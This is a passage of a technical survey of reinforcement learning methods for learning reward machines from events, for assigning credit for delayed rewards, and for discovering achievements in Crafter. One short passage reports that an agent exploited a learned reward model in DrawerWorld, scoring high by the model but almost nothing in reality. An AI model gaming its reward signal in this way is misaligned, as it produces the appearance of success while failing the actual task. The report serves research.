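Krug and Neider tested the algorithm on a 15-by-11 version of Office World, with either discrete or continuous positions, where the agent had to visit three places in order. They also changed Mountain Car, a standard control problem, so that the car had to climb the right hill, return to the valley and nearly stop, and then climb the left hill. Ordinary Q-learning did badly in the discrete tasks, and a DQN that took the last 100 states as input did badly in the continuous ones. Agents that inferred their own symbolic machines reached the best possible score in the discrete tasks and good but not optimal scores in the continuous ones. The inference probably didn't cause the shortfall, because agents that started with the correct machine also fell short in the continuous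 tasks.

In continuous Office World, the edges of the learned boxes were within about 0.002 of the true ones. But the task that Krug and Neider examine in detail gave rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three places, so the reward marked the end of each stage. The coffee task gives the solver much less information because its only reward comes at the end. Boxes also suit states that consist of a few meaningful numbers. With images as input, a range of brightness for each pixel would describe a key poorly.

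### Learning what the events look like

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), a person specifies the reward machine and the agent learns to recognize the events. The agent first trains a classifier on recorded runs in which every state has correct event labels. After that, it receives neither true labels nor true rewards. Given any machine that uses the same events, it classifies each state it reaches, feeds the result to the machine and learns from the reward the machine outputs.

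An accurate classifier is not much use if the agent never reaches a state where anything happens. Li and colleagues therefore add reward shaping based on an estimate of how close the agent is to completing each transition of the machine. Suppose the agent is in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$. Each transition out of $u$ has a condition $\varphi$, a reward $r$ and a next machine state $u'$. The estimate is

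$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{(\varphi,\,r,\,u')} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big).$$

$V_\varphi(s)$ is the value of a reachability subtask in which the agent earns 1 as soon as it makes $\varphi$ true. $v(u')$ is a rough value for the next machine state and does not depend on the agent's location.

Five basic events can form more than four billion ($2^{32}$) different conditions, so the agent can't learn a value function for each. It instead learns ten, one for the presence and one for the absence of each event, and combines them by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The minimum can be far too high. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the nearest red object is two steps away, the nearest triangle is three steps away, and the only red triangle is eight steps away. The values for "red" and "triangle" are 0.9 and 0.81, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.81, although the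 correct value is 0.478. Boolean task algebra avoids this problem by storing a separate value for every goal.

The errors do limited harm because reward shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward of $\lambda\,(\gamma V(s',u') - V(s,u))$, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight.

The experiments used two environments. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid with six colored shapes, and its training data was 5,000 random runs of 100 steps. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Li and colleagues recorded 350 runs by controlling the arm by hand, each involving at most one box. The table gives average returns over five training runs, measured with the true labels. The last column shows an agent whose reward model learned to predict each whole task's rewards directly, with the test tasks known in advance.

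| Task | Best recorded run | Full method | Without shaping | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| The same sequence, repeated | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| All six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
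| Find and lift the green box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The full method also outperformed every recorded run on a task that required picking up all three boxes in order, which none of those runs had done. Two agents trained to imitate the recorded runs did badly on every task. The robot needed shaping to succeed and failed completely without it. A simpler kind of shaping, which considered only the machine state, worked well on some of the grid tasks but scored zero on all the robot tasks, because it gave no guidance until an event had occurred.

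These results are strong evidence for learning events separately and combining them afterwards. However, the method used many labels, with about half a million labelled states in the GeoGrid data. A hand-written function in the simulator labelled these states, but a real robot would need people or another model to do it. An agent that generates its own rewards may also learn to exploit its classifier's mistakes. Something similar happened with the whole-task reward model in DrawerWorld, where the agent earned high rewards according to the model but almost none in reality.

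### Finding stages in raw images

Wang, Wang and colleagues describe A2RL (Abductive Abstract Reinforcement Learning) in *From End-to-end to Step-by-step*. The method starts with neither events nor a machine, and builds a state machine from pixels using information about where the agent gets stuck.

Their main example is a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava, and sometimes has to find a key and unlock a door first. An agent that has only learned to reach the goal when the door is open fails on a map where it is locked. The longer the agent goes without reward, the more likely it is to switch to random actions. If these happen to open the door, the agent recognises a familiar kind of state and can return to its old policy. The algorithm then groups the images from the random phase into a new stage. It trains one network to recognise this stage and another to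 get from it to the old stage, with an invented reward for arriving. An event in this machine is a change from one stage to another, such as unlocking the door.

Wang and colleagues tested A2RL on three kinds of map, each with three levels of increasing difficulty, and on Dietterich's Taxi task with images as input. They compared it with PPO and D3QN, two standard deep learning methods; RUDDER, a method designed for delayed reward; and an agent that had a handmade state machine. On the maps, A2RL's reward dropped whenever the level changed and recovered once A2RL added a new stage. PPO, D3QN and RUDDER failed to converge on the final levels. In Taxi, the standard methods eventually did as well as the agent with the handmade machine, but A2RL reached that performance in far fewer steps.

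The sequence of levels probably helped A2RL a lot, because random actions only had to get past one new kind of obstacle at a time. It can't explain A2RL's whole advantage, because the standard methods trained on the same levels, and A2RL also did well in Taxi without them. But a designer who arranges levels this way has already partly divided up the task.

The learned skills transferred only partly. After training on random maps, A2RL solved fewer than 10% of 50 new maps, although it often completed some of the subtasks. With further training on the new maps, it usually reached a success rate above 50% within 50,000 steps, while the standard methods failed to converge.

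### When the detectors make mistakes

All of these machines depend on recognising events correctly. In the coffee task, one false detection of coffee moves the machine to the "coffee" state, and the agent sets off for the office with nothing to deliver. If the detector misses the coffee, the agent keeps looking for coffee it already has. The machine cannot correct either mistake, because its state is its only memory.

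Rare events make this worse. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, in a building where 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that it is right is only

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65.$$

Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore doesn't commit to a single machine state. It keeps a probability for each one and updates them after every step:

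$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\,\ell} P(\ell)\, b_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}\{\delta_u(u,\ell) = u'\}$$

Here $b_t(u)$ is the probability of machine state $u$ at time $t$, and $P(\ell)$ is the probability that the events $\ell$ really occurred. After one detection, the agent gives "coffee" a probability of 0.65 and "no coffee" 0.35. The policy network takes these probabilities as input, so the agent can learn to act differently under uncertainty.

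As with noisy payoffs, inference goes wrong if the machine has to fit every run exactly. Prob-IRM draws ten plausible sequences of events for each recorded run and gives each distinct sequence a penalty that grows with how often it comes up. The solver then looks for the machine that minimizes its size plus the penalties for the sequences it gets wrong, which lets it ignore rare errors while still accounting for common patterns. For each episode, the agent compares its final probabilities with the actual outcome, which can be success, failure or neither. If the average mismatch is too large, the solver searches again, and the agent keeps the new machine only if its total is lower.

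Parac and colleagues tested this on three tasks in Office World and three in Water World, the environment with moving balls. They set the probability that a detection was correct to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were noisy. These noise levels are milder than they sound, because at 80% the coffee sensor would still be right about 99.5% of the time in any given cell.

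Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as an agent with the correct handmade machine on every task except visiting A, B, C and D with 80% sensors, where one difficult set of maps lowered its average. It usually took longer to reach that level because it had to find the machine first. ISA, an earlier inference method that assumes its labels are correct, did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A PPO agent with a recurrent network as memory failed on all the Office World tasks and on the hardest Water World task.

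Longer tasks are harder because each additional required event lowers the chance of a run without sensor errors. With 80% sensors, Prob-IRM handled three locations in a row, but its performance began to drop at four and was very poor at five. The solver's share of training time also grew, from almost nothing on the coffee task to as much as 75% on the hardest version of the A, B, C and D task.

Parac and colleagues also tried simple classifiers, probably closer to real detectors, that were trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their F1 score, an accuracy measure that is 1 for a perfect detector, averaged 0.95 for mail but only 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM and the agent with the handmade reward machine both failed to learn the coffee task fully, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse.

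The probabilities can become inaccurate if the agent stands still, because each detection counts as new evidence even when the agent is looking at the same cell as before. If it stays at the coffee machine for two more steps and the sensor keeps detecting coffee, the probability of "coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments.

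### What people still supply, and what they can read

| Method | Events | Machine | Other help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krug and Neider | Learned as formulas | Learned | A template for the formulas and the number allowed per machine state |
| Shehab and colleagues | Learned as groups of cells | Learned | A model of the environment, an expert's policy and a limit on the machine's size |
| Li and colleagues | Learned from labelled runs | Supplied | The list of events and the labels |
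| Wang and colleagues | Learned from images | Learned | Levels of increasing difficulty, except in Taxi |
| Parac and colleagues | Noisy detectors supplied | Learned | The sensors' error rates and the true outcome of each episode |

None of these papers reports a test of whether people can understand the machines. The symbolic machines are probably the easiest to read, since a person can look up each box on a map, but they contain some clutter, such as transitions for positions between cells that the agent can never occupy. The patrol machine is small enough to follow, but its labels are only numbers, so a person has to notice that label 2 covers the cells of one room. Wang and colleagues write their machine as logical rules, in which "key" and "door" are names they chose for what the networks respond to. The machines in Ground-Compose-Reinforce are readable because a person wrote them, but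 what counts as "red" depends on a neural network.

A readable machine may also capture sensor errors along with the rules for earning reward. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the correct handmade machine. False detections gradually strengthened that agent's belief that it had finished the task, which ended its episodes too early. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, whose structure reflected the sensors' errors.

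## Delayed reward: tracing a payoff back to the earlier event that earned it

Without a reward machine to track past events, an agent has to work out from its rewards which earlier event made a later payoff possible.

The key-to-door task, which Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common test of whether an agent can trace a reward back to an earlier event. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with three rooms. The agent spends 15 steps in the first room, where it can pick up a key for no reward, then 60 steps in a second, where each apple it collects brings a reward of 1. In the last room it has up to 10 steps to open a door, which brings a reward of 5 if it has the key and nothing otherwise.

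The agent earns the reward of 5 by picking up the key, but receives it at least 60 steps later, at the door. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that reward adds less than 0.01 to the value of the pickup. Splitting the reward by source doesn't solve this, because a value head for the door still has to connect the reward to a key picked up at least 60 steps earlier.

One-step updates, such as those in Q-learning, pass value back one step at a time. In a simple chain of states with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the value estimate for a state 60 steps before the reward needs about 600 episodes to reach half its correct value. If each estimate is instead the average of all its past targets, it needs more than $10^{25}$ episodes, because the early targets of zero stay in the average. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct errors in value estimates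 can grow exponentially with the delay.

Monte Carlo methods avoid this by using the whole return that followed an action. The classic example is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, meaning it adjusts the policy directly. After an episode, it changes the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the return that came afterwards. But the return after picking up the key includes all the apples, and their number varies for reasons unrelated to the key. If every step in the second room adds independent noise to the return, a longer room increases the variance without changing the effect of the key. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that credit based on time goes to every action before an outcome, whether or not the action helped cause it.

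### RUDDER: rewarding changes in the predicted return

RUDDER gives the agent reward at the moment when the expected outcome changes. A recurrent network called an LSTM goes through the episode and predicts its total undiscounted return at every step. If $\hat g_t$ is the prediction at step $t$, the new reward is

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose there are no apples and the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes. When it has the key, it opens the door 80% of the time. An accurate network predicts 2 at the start, 4 after the pickup and 5 once the door is open, so the redistributed rewards are 2, 2 and 1. If the agent leaves the first room without the key, the prediction falls from 2 to 0 and the agent immediately receives −2.

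The redistributed rewards add up to the original return, with a correction at the end for any remaining prediction error. Every policy keeps its expected return, so even a poor redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the best redistribution, the expected reward for a step is the difference between consecutive Q-values under the original reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

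The expected future reward is then always zero, and the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. A prediction may also jump by chance, such as when the key appears next to the agent. That jump is part of the reward for the next action whichever action the agent takes, so on average it doesn't favour any of them.

A network can predict the return well without identifying the event that earned it. If the screen still shows the key when the agent reaches the door, the network can predict the return from that screen without using the earlier pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem. To counter it, they give the network the differences between successive observations and train it to predict the final return early in the episode.

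One test of RUDDER, Trace-Back, uses a 15-by-15 grid where only the first two moves matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to reach 90% of the best return. The fastest competing method, a form of reward shaping, needed about 35,900. Q(λ), which passes values back over several steps at a time, needed about 187,000.

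The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 games and raised the final score in 29. In Asterix, the final score rose from 29,513 to 102,930, but in Asteroids the average score during training fell from 22,065 to 4,905. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, for example. In Seaquest, RUDDER moved reward to the moment when the submarine surfaces to refill its oxygen.

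*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler successors. Some fit a reward to each step so that the rewards sum to the episode's return, and one divides the return equally among the steps. As with hidden reward sources, matching the total is a weak requirement, because one episode gives a single equation with an unknown for every step. Finding out which steps mattered requires a varied set of episodes.

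### Synthetic returns: what each past state adds

Raposo and colleagues break down the reward on each step instead of the return of the whole episode. They train three networks, $b$, $c$ and $g$, to minimise

$$\Big(r_t - b(s_t) - g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)\Big)^2.$$

Here $b(s_t)$ is the reward predicted from the current state alone, and $c(s_k)$ is the amount that an earlier state $s_k$ adds. The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states contribute to the reward prediction at this step. In the key-to-door task, the gate should be open at the door and closed while the agent collects apples.

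The network $c$ doesn't take the later state as input, so the agent can evaluate it as soon as it picks up the key. It then learns from the reward

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The term $c(s_t)$ is the synthetic return. Ordinary one-step learning can handle the rest, because the agent now gets a reward within a few steps of the actions that led to the key.

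IMPALA is an actor-critic, so like A3C it learns a policy and a value function together. IMPALA alone learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key reliably, while IMPALA with synthetic returns learned to do both. The synthetic return jumped when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero when it ate apples. In a second test, the agent played Catch, a game of catching falling balls, and received the reward for 20 attempts only at the end. IMPALA with synthetic returns caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million.

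In the Atari game Skiing, the player doesn't learn how many gates it missed until the end. The best runs with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. Raposo and colleagues also report that results varied widely between runs and were highly sensitive to settings, so the best runs make the method look more reliable than it is.

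The sum also doesn't determine how to divide credit when several earlier states predict the same reward. Suppose the agent always crosses a red tile on its way to the key. Assigning 5 to the tile and 0 to the key fits the data as well as the reverse. An agent trained on the first, incorrect assignment might learn to visit the tile and leave the key. RUDDER's theorem doesn't apply here, because this method adds a bonus for the early state without subtracting anything from the later reward.

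### COCOA: would the reward have come anyway?

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, compare what followed an action with what would usually have followed from the same state. Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis or COCOA, defines the contribution of action $a$ in state $s$ to a later rewarding outcome $u$ as

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

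The first fraction compares how often $u$ follows if the agent takes $a$ with how often it follows under the current policy. By Bayes' rule, this equals the second fraction, which is easier to learn. A network predicts which action the agent took from the state and a later outcome. If including the outcome doesn't change the prediction, the action made no difference to the outcome.

A rewarding outcome is a kind of event, and the amount of detail its definition keeps is critical. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and can't open the door without it.

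| Later outcome | Probability that the agent took the key | Contribution of taking the key |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door for 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ate an apple | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ate an apple in a state that includes the key | 1 | 1 |
| Ate an apple in a state without the key | 0 | −1 |

If "ate an apple" is treated as one event, taking the key gets no credit for it, which is correct. If every state is treated as its own outcome, taking the key gets full credit for every apple the agent eats while carrying it. These errors cancel on average over many episodes, but within one episode the agent either has the key or doesn't, so all the noise from the apple rewards enters the credit for the decision about the key.

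COCOA adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\,R_t + \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid S_t)\sum_{k\ge1} w(S_t,a,U_{t+k})\,R_{t+k}\Big].$$

The first term treats the immediate reward as REINFORCE does. The second multiplies each later reward by the contribution of every action the agent could have taken. This gradient estimate is correct on average if the contributions are exact and the outcome fully predicts the reward, but its variance depends on how outcomes are defined. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, using states as outcomes gives exactly the REINFORCE update. For tasks with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, they also prove that using outcomes with less information about earlier actions never increases the variance. The variance is lowest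 when the outcome is just the size of the reward.

The main test of COCOA is a one-dimensional key-to-door track in which the agent chooses whether to take the key on the first step. With 100 steps between key and door and exact contributions, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. Hindsight credit assignment, an earlier method that uses states as outcomes, did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also did best when all the methods had to learn their models. As the distance grew, the fraction of treasures collected fell for every other method but stayed fairly stable for COCOA.

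Outcomes can also be too coarse in practice. Suppose the treasure and each apple are worth 1, and the agent always eats nine apples. A reward of 1 then occurs ten times with the key and nine times without it, so taking the key contributes 10/9.5 − 1, or about 0.05, to that outcome. The exact calculation would still be correct on average, but a network has to detect a much smaller difference. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the distracting rewards, the version that identified outcomes by size did noticeably worse, while a version that learned features of the rewarding objects still did well.

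### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA's first term credits each action with its whole immediate reward, even if that reward is pure noise. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness, which doesn't show up on the key-to-door track because the first step there brings no random reward. The paper's method, R-HCA, applies the hindsight comparison to immediate rewards too, by starting the inner sum at $k=0$. In a simple two-action problem with noisy rewards, this reduced the variance of the gradient from 5.99 to 0.11.

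In a 50-step task where only the first action mattered, R-HCA learned much faster than COCOA, even when both had exact hindsight probabilities. Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of Catch in which the paddle locks after a few steps and every step brings a random reward. When the paddle locked after 4 steps and the noise was ±1.5, R-HCA did well while an ordinary actor-critic almost completely failed. With noise of ±0.5, the actor-critic was best at nearly every delay. It was far better at Lunar Lander, where informative rewards soon follow each action.

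Hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy, so the network has to relearn them as the agent improves. The network can learn about a rewarding outcome only after the agent has reached it, a serious limitation when rewards are sparse. *Look Back* (2026) instead uses a learned model of the world to generate counterfactual experience, and finds that this can reduce the number of real interactions needed in the key-to-door track and a related task.

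### A separate trace for each reward component

Splitting the reward by source can make it easier to trace through time. Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a target that mixes one-step and Monte Carlo learning:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\big[\lambda_{t+1} G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda_{t+1})\hat V(S_{t+1})\big]$$

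With $\lambda = 1$, the $\lambda$-return is the full return, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the one-step target. An algorithm can compute the updates as it goes by keeping a trace for each earlier state. The trace is a weight that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step and determines how much later prediction errors change that state's value estimate. Chunked-TD sets $\lambda$ to the predicted probability of the transition that occurred, so credit passes quickly through predictable stretches, and the algorithm relies more on its value estimate after an unlikely transition.

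This fails in a key-to-door task with irrelevant noise. In the version tested, four lights switch on or off at random on every step, and each gives a small reward when it is on. Each pattern of lights has probability 1/16, so a single trace shrinks by a factor of at least 16 per step and is practically gone after 98 steps.

The component-wise version keeps a value head and a trace for each reward component. Its $\lambda$ depends only on how predictable that component's state variable is:

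$$\lambda^i_{t+1} = \hat P(x^i_{t+2} \mid x_{t+1})$$

The lights no longer weaken the treasure's trace, so the treasure's head learns almost as if it used Monte Carlo returns for the treasure alone. The agent adds the heads' value estimates to choose an action, as in Q-decomposition.

Over 5,000 episodes, this agent missed the treasure 669 times on average, compared with 1,881 times for the best agent with a fixed $\lambda$ and 2,285 times for Chunked-TD with a single trace. Exploration alone accounts for nearly all of the 669 misses. If the rate of random moves fell steadily during the first 500 episodes, an agent that preferred the right actions from the beginning would still miss the treasure about 668 times.

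The benefit depends on having the right split, which Ramesh and colleagues supplied by hand. They also used tables of values over the full state, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method would work with images.

### Sharing credit between the key and the door

The agent must pick up the key and open the door to earn the reward of 5. Skipping either one would lose the whole reward, so assessing each action separately gives each a credit of 5, which adds up to twice the reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the reward using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

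Let $Y$ be the return the agent received, and let $Y_Z$ be the return it would have received if a baseline policy had chosen the actions in the set $Z$. The loss from replacing those actions is $f(Z) = Y - Y_Z$. In an episode with $T$ actions, the credit for action $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

This is the extra loss from replacing action $t$, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced. Suppose the baseline neither takes keys nor opens doors. Replacing the pickup first loses 5, but replacing it once the door opening has already been replaced loses nothing more. The pickup therefore gets the average, 2.5, and so does opening the door.

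There are too many sets of actions to try them all, so the algorithm samples some and simulates what would have happened. The credits for an episode add up to its return minus the return from replacing every action. Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits leads to the same optimal policies as training on the original reward.

The method was combined with PPO and tested on a 100-step task with a skill branch, where the last action determines the reward, and a luck branch, where a coin flip does. Without extra noise, several other methods did as well or better. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the new method succeeded more often than all the others.

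Another task required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered a smaller reward for giving up at any point. Every method began with one recorded success, so the task mainly tested how well each could learn from it. Only the Shapley agent still worked beyond 10 steps, and it needed a special replay buffer to do so. It also simulated 16 alternative episodes for each real one, and it didn't outperform the other methods when Li and colleagues counted all the simulated steps.

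The credits depend heavily on the baseline. On a 13-step route through a small grid with a key and a door, a random baseline gave nearly equal credit to every step, because a random agent would probably have gone wrong at any of them. A baseline that headed for the goal but ignored walls gave almost no credit to the steps after the door. Li and colleagues treat both results as valid, because each measures the agent's improvement over a different baseline.

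### Credit for a language-model agent's tools

A similar problem arises when a language model answers a question by calling a series of tools, such as database searches. The outputs fill up its context, so a compressor shortens them, but if it removes something the model needs, the model may have to call a tool again. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose what fraction $r_i$ of each tool output to keep. A session ends with a reward for a correct answer minus a penalty for the tokens used, and TRACER also subtracts a penalty for repeated calls after each compression.

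These signals don't identify which cut was responsible. TRACER first divides the penalty $P$ equally among the $k$ tool outputs present, so each receives $-P/k$. It then adds a credit specific to each output:

$$\text{credit}_i = \lambda_{\text{save}}(1-r_i)\frac{\text{tok}_i}{T_{\text{base}}} - \big[\hat C(a) - \hat C(a;\, r_i = 1)\big]$$

The first term rewards the tokens saved, where $\text{tok}_i$ is the length of the output and $T_{\text{base}}$ is the usual length of an uncompressed session. The second term uses a learned model to compare the predicted cost $\hat C$ of the chosen cuts $a$ with the predicted cost if output $i$ had stayed whole. Suppose a query result makes up 20% of a usual session and the policy keeps a quarter of it. With the weights in the experiments, the saving adds 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.045 to the credit. If the cut leads to 0.6 extra calls on average, the calls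 subtract 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, even before counting their tokens. The credit is then negative, so the policy learns to keep more.

The learned model can be wrong, so TRACER ignores it for the first 20 training episodes and phases it in over the next 10. On 40 new queries at a large e-commerce company, TRACER used 29–46% fewer tokens than an agent that kept everything, depending on the compressor. A fixed ratio for each type of tool saved 11–28%, with slightly lower success rates. On held-out episodes, the model's predictions of repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual numbers.

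Restoring one output at a time can count the same blame twice. If two outputs contain the same table and TRACER cuts both, keeping either one would have avoided the repeated call, so each gets the full blame. Shapley values would divide the blame between them. The predicted cost also leaves out whether the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer affects the individual tools only through the signal they all share.

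### When a correlation is not a contribution

COCOA learns from observed frequencies, which normally can't distinguish a cause from something that occurs alongside it. Here they can, because the policy chooses randomly among the actions in a given state, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns treatments. This no longer works if the choice depended on something missing from the recorded state. For example, if the data came from a person who took the key only when they could see plenty of apples in the next room, the key would appear to produce apples.

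The agent also has to vary its behaviour. If it always takes the key, the probability of that action is 1 with or without hindsight, so the contribution is 1/1 − 1 = 0. Shapley credit is also zero if the baseline is the agent's own unvarying policy. A zero doesn't harm learning, because there is no other behaviour to compare, but a person who read it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the key was useless.

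*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method that tries to separate skill from luck by considering a different action with everything else unchanged. The method's value estimates can use hindsight information, such as how many apples happened to be in the room, and subtracting these estimates from the return removes some of the luck. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this information must not rule out any action the policy could have taken. If an estimate used the fact that the door opened, which reveals that the agent had the key, subtracting the estimate would also remove the reward that the key had earned.

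*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits a language-model agent with the difference between its team's reward with and without that agent. Here too, the reward without the agent is a fair baseline only if that run does not depend on the output being assessed.

Li and colleagues hold luck constant by reusing the observed rewards and transitions, but only while the simulated and real episodes have exactly the same state and action. In the key-to-door task, the state normally includes whether the agent has the key. A simulation without the key therefore can't match the real episode again before the end, and it has to draw new random outcomes throughout the apple room, so the noise from the apples no longer cancels. Matching only the variables that affect the apples would fix this, but the algorithm would need a state abstraction that leaves out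 the key.

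## Crafter: discovering achievements without labels

In the key-to-door task, the agent has to connect one reward with one earlier event. Crafter, a survival game that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), has a network of such connections. The agent explores a new map of 64 by 64 cells in every episode and sees only an image of its inventory and the cells around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and survive monsters, and it can collect materials and make tools. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

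The game has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table and defeating a zombie. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode and nothing for repeating it. Its reward also rises or falls by 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses.

Rewards in Crafter are sparse because an episode can last thousands of steps and contains at most 22 achievement rewards. The task is compositional because many achievements require earlier ones. To mine a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it makes from wood, coal and iron while standing near a table and a furnace. Mining iron takes a stone pickaxe, and mining stone takes a wooden one. The diamond therefore comes after nine other achievements. An agent that managed each of these ten achievements 90% of the time would get the diamond in 35% of episodes.

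Each achievement is a natural reward source, but Hafner's rules hide the achievement counts from the agent, so it sees an unlabeled reward of 1 and has to work out what earned it. The amount doesn't help, because a drink of water earns the same reward as a diamond, unlike in UpNDown, where cars and flags bring different rewards. The agent also has to remember what it has already done, because a second drink earns nothing. A reward machine that recorded every combination of completed achievements could need up to $2^{22}$ states, or about 4.2 million, although the dependencies between achievements rule many of them out.

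Hafner scores agents by a kind of geometric mean of their success rates $s_i$, in percent, over all the episodes in the first million steps of training:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1$$

This favours rare achievements. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0 to 1% multiplies $1+S$ by 1.032, while raising the rate for wood from 90 to 95% multiplies it by only 1.002.

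### Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. A simple PPO agent trained for a billion steps, which took under an hour on one graphics card, earned about 90% of the maximum reward.

Matthews and colleagues therefore built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors, 65 achievements and 19 kinds of creature. Potions have different effects in every episode, so the agent has to test them each time. In early experiments every achievement was worth 1, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons, where they usually died quickly. The researchers then made achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 depending on difficulty, for a maximum total of 226. The agent can now tell from the size of a reward how hard the achievement was, but not which one it was.

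Recurrent PPO, which has a memory, did best in Matthews and colleagues' billion-step tests, but no agent made progress on the two hardest groups of achievements. Exploration bonuses didn't help. The researchers suspect that the reward is dense enough to learn from without bonuses, and that the bonuses may distract the agent. As training went on, the agents with memory defeated fewer zombies, which live only on the surface, because these agents were leaving it early for the larger rewards underground.

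### Grouping rewards into achievements

*Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (Zhou and Garg, 2023) uses the fact that each achievement gives a reward only once per episode, so two rewards of 1 in the same episode must come from different achievements. Its method, Structured Exploration with Achievements (SEA), starts with recorded episodes from an ordinary agent. It then trains a network to represent each rewarded transition as a vector, so that vectors from the same episode are far apart.

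Let $\bar D_\tau$ contain the distances between all pairs of rewarded transitions in episode $\tau$, divided by the largest. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\det\big(\exp(-k \bar D_\tau)\big)\big],$$

where the exponential applies to each entry separately and $k$ is a constant. If all the vectors are far apart, the matrix is close to the identity and the loss is close to its minimum of −1. If two vectors coincide, the matrix has two equal rows and its determinant is 0.

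Maximising the average distance would be simpler, but it can merge achievements. Suppose each vector is a single number and an episode has four achievements. Placing them at 0, 0, 1 and 1 makes the two achievements in each pair indistinguishable, yet it gives a higher average distance (0.67) than spacing them evenly at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 (0.56). With $k = 3$, the determinant is 0 for the paired arrangement and about 0.65 for the even one, so maximising the determinant would select the even one.

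This loss doesn't pull together examples of the same achievement from different episodes, so SEA relies on the network to give similar transitions similar vectors. It then groups the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If a new transition is too far from every cluster, SEA treats it as an unknown achievement. With a million steps of data from Crafter, the clusters matched the true achievements more than 99% of the time. A network trained only to predict the reward didn't produce meaningful clusters in Crafter, which makes sense because predicting the reward doesn't require distinguishing one reward of 1 from another. Zhou and Garg found that the reward-prediction network separated sources better in some environments where the once-only rule doesn't hold.

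### From clusters to a plan

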